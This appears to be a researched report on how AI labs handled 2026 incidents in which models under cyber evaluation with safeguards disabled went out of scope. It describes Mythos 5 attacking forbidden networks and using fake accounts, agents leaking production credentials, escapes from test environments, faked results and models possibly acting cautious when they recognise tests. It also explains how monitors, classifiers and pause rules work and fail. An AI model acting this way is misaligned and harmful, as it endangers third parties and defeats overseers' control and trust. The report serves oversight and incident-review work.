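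The closest comparison for the time and effort a joint review would take is a clean-up of training environments that Anthropic carried out in April 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and allowed those back only after repairs. Although the clean-up covered training tasks rather than exceptions, it suggests that a full review takes a lot of time and effort and can find many problems.

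### When withdrawal is the wrong remedy

A cyber evaluation is supposed to measure how well a model can hack, and it can't do that if a filter stops the model from trying. Anthropic ran its current cyber classifiers on the transcripts of its three main incidents. Every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), probably because the instructions describe an attack exercise. When Anthropic ran the classifiers on the models' actions alone, they still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

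Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its classifiers block 95 of the 100 at the start. The model would score about 3. That might be a fair measure of the product as sold, but a developer who mistook it for the model's ability would be badly unprepared if someone got past the classifiers or stole the model.

The argument is weaker for internet access. Irregular says that controlled access is "at times critical" because real attackers use the internet, which implies that some tests can do without it. Agents that only need to download tools could get them from a machine inside the test network, provided that machine can't reach anything outside that network. An investigator should therefore judge each exception separately, even if one person approved them all at once.

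A temporary withdrawal is easier to justify. OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym, and Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its work.

### What changed after the 2026 incidents

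| Organisation | Change | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Staff must justify internet access, which used to be the default | The exception |
| AISI | Finer network controls for cyber tests | The exception, by narrowing it |
| AISI | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions | The exception, by adding a safeguard |
| AISI | Checks that the intended solution works | The accompanying fault, which was misconfigured prompts |
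| OpenAI | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk tests, apart from a cached service for specific needs | The exception for fetching software, by narrowing it |
| OpenAI | Wider monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, with a 30-minute rule for pausing | The exception, by adding a safeguard |
| OpenAI | Clear rules for who hears about a warning and who can stop a test | The accompanying fault, which was that earlier warnings went nowhere |
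| Anthropic | No internet by default, with a check before every evaluation | The accompanying fault, which was an open connection |
| Anthropic | Explicit limits in every prompt, and solvable tasks | Accompanying gaps in the design of the tests |
| Anthropic | Live monitoring that ends a run if the model exceeds its scope | The exception, by adding a safeguard |

All three kept the exception they had in common and rebuilt the protections around it. None announced that it would switch the classifiers back on for these tests. Keeping the exception is reasonable because the tests need it, but it means the new protections have to work.

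Repairing only the accompanying faults would have left much of the risk, because agents at AISI went out of scope even in some runs with correct instructions. The faulty prompts still mattered, since Mythos 5 tried to attack a forbidden part of the network in 7 of the 10 runs that had them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

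AISI now requires that internet access be "actively justified rather than a default". This changes how exceptions get approved, while most of the other measures change what happens afterwards. The requirement's value depends on how demanding the approver is. In July, AISI already had a justification, since agents needed to download tools. The approver would do better to ask why a narrower connection wouldn't be enough.

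Anthropic's requirements apply to every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it follows them too. Before a run, the organisation should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape from it. This test should be closely supervised and done without internet access. Prompts should give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). Such claims were wrong in Anthropic's own incidents, and an instruction still applies even if someone leaves the connection open.

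The requirements don't cover every similar exception. Some partners have access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for other purposes, and at the end of August, Anthropic was still writing equivalent rules for them.

### Pausing first or blocking first

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to a run and let the run continue. Under the new rule they should have paused it, because the alert was real even though they could explain it.

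The two periods can add up to an hour. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents uploaded a file to Hugging Face and, only 29 minutes later, shared credentials from its production systems. The rule therefore works only if the monitors catch earlier and milder signs. OpenAI's replay suggests that they would have caught such signs more than a day earlier. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

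Anthropic's monitor for its internal tests blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. This is faster than alerting someone first, but a false alarm ends a harmless run. Irregular warns that most existing tools flag the legitimate attacks that make up a cyber evaluation. The harmful behaviour occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so a monitor that wrongly stopped 1% of harmless runs would stop about 100 of them for each harmful one.

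The tester can repeat those runs. But the monitor may mostly stop runs in which the model is attacking well, which is a worse problem because the final score would again understate the model's ability. Someone should compare the stopped runs with the others before relying on the score.

### A register entry

A register lists every live exception in one place, so a reviewer can see which ones depend on each other. Irregular plans to document the set-up, assumptions and parameters of each test with its customers, which would supply much of the content. This entry is invented:

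| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exception | No. 14: cyber classifiers off during hacking tests |
| Covers | Model A, on the isolated test network only |
| Reason | With the classifiers on, most tasks end before the model can attempt them |
| Owner | Head of security, who does not report to the testing team |
| Assumptions, each with a check | Test machines can't reach the internet (try to connect before every batch). Every task has a permitted solution (run a known solution). No fictional target shares a name with a real organisation (search before every batch). Someone can stop a run at any hour (monthly drill). |
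| Compensating safeguards | Network isolation, and a live monitor on separate machines that doesn't rely on the model's reasoning |
| Linked exceptions | No. 9: test machines may use a shared software server. No. 17: only one person is on call at night. |
| Stop condition | If a test machine contacts an outside address, or the monitor is down for five minutes, all runs stop automatically. Only the owner can restart them, after a written explanation of the cause. |
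| Review date | 1 March 2027, or before the first run with a new model or a changed network, if that is sooner |

Exception 9 weakens the first assumption and exception 17 weakens the last, so the owner should review all three together. The restart condition requires the cause to be identified because OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July after closing one route, and the isolation failed again the next day.

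A register can become a formality, especially if staff copy old entries forward at each renewal. It also can't show exceptions that nobody entered. To find those, an auditor can compare the register with the actual settings, for example by listing every machine on which a filter is off.

### Replaying the incident

To test a change, an investigator should first reproduce the harm under the old conditions. If the harm doesn't recur, a clean result after the change doesn't show that the change worked. Once the harm has been reproduced, the investigator should make the change, keep everything else the same and repeat the run.

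The number of repetitions needed depends on how common the harm was. Mythos 5 went out of scope in about 21% of its runs at AISI. If a change had no effect, the chance of 13 clean runs in a row would be about 5% (0.79¹³), so 13 clean runs would be fairly good evidence that the change worked. For harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs, the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean runs. Both figures assume independent runs, which AISI's weren't. Starting the replay just before the harmful decision is therefore usually better, because the harm is more common from that point.

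Anthropic did this with newer models on the transcripts of three incidents, and counted how often each model held back on the next turn.

| Transcript | Model from the incident | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 23% | 100% | About 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | About 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 17% | About 48% | About 82% |

Opus 5 almost never held back on the second transcript, so replaying only the first incident would wrongly suggest that replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5 solved the problem. Results for safeguards vary too. The classifier that blocks risky actions in Claude Code would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic cautions that these replays cover a single turn and start from another model's actions, so they don't show how a new model would behave from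 the beginning.

### Trying a different combination of conditions

A replay can pass just because the change blocks the exact route that caused the last incident. OpenAI's July repairs would have passed such a test. The investigator also needs to vary the conditions, preferably including those identified in the map of shared parts.

Four conditions with two settings each make 16 combinations. If that is too many to test, five set-ups are enough to include every pair of settings at least once:

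| Set-up | Task | Simulated internet | Live monitor | Messages from other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solvable | Closed | On | None |
| 2 | Solvable | Open | Off | Present |
| 3 | Impossible | Closed | Off | Present |
| 4 | Impossible | Open | On | Present |
| 5 | Impossible | Open | Off | None |

These five don't include every group of three settings, so it's worth adding a sixth in which all four conditions are bad.

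Testing on a simulated internet protects outsiders but makes good results harder to interpret. Both AISI and Anthropic found that newer models did much less harm than Mythos 5 in simulations. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested, as XenoSpectrum reports.

Bad results are more informative than clean ones, because a model that behaves well in a test might behave differently outside it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-ran AISI's incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model calls the situation simulated in its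 reasoning.

Containment tests largely avoid this difficulty, because a blocked connection stays blocked whatever the model believes. That is a good reason to fix the environment even if the model also gets better training. AISI (2026) wrote in October that evaluation environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as ...".

### Signs of a poor investigation

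- It ends at "no policy was breached". The report should go on to explain why the policy allowed the harm, and who could have changed it.
- It only adds a rule or retraining. Training can help, but Anthropic's evidence suggests that it isn't enough alone. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, a version of Mythos 5 with more training in respecting boundaries averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version. That is an improvement, but the behaviour didn't disappear.
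- It never questions the approver's assumptions. AISI did question its own after the July incident. A report that discusses only the model's conduct leaves the same assumptions in place for the next test.
- It names no test of success. "We have strengthened our monitoring" could be true whatever happens next. "The monitor must stop a simulated breakout within five minutes in 19 of 20 drills" is a claim that can turn out false.

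The third problem is the hardest to fix from inside the company, because the investigator may work for the approver. Outsiders can help if they have enough access. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and hear confidential information from employees. METR also wants companies to track such incidents systematically. According to The Decoder, it has already recorded 44 across the major developers, including escapes from test environments and faked results. A company that treats each incident in isolation may never notice when several began with the same exception.
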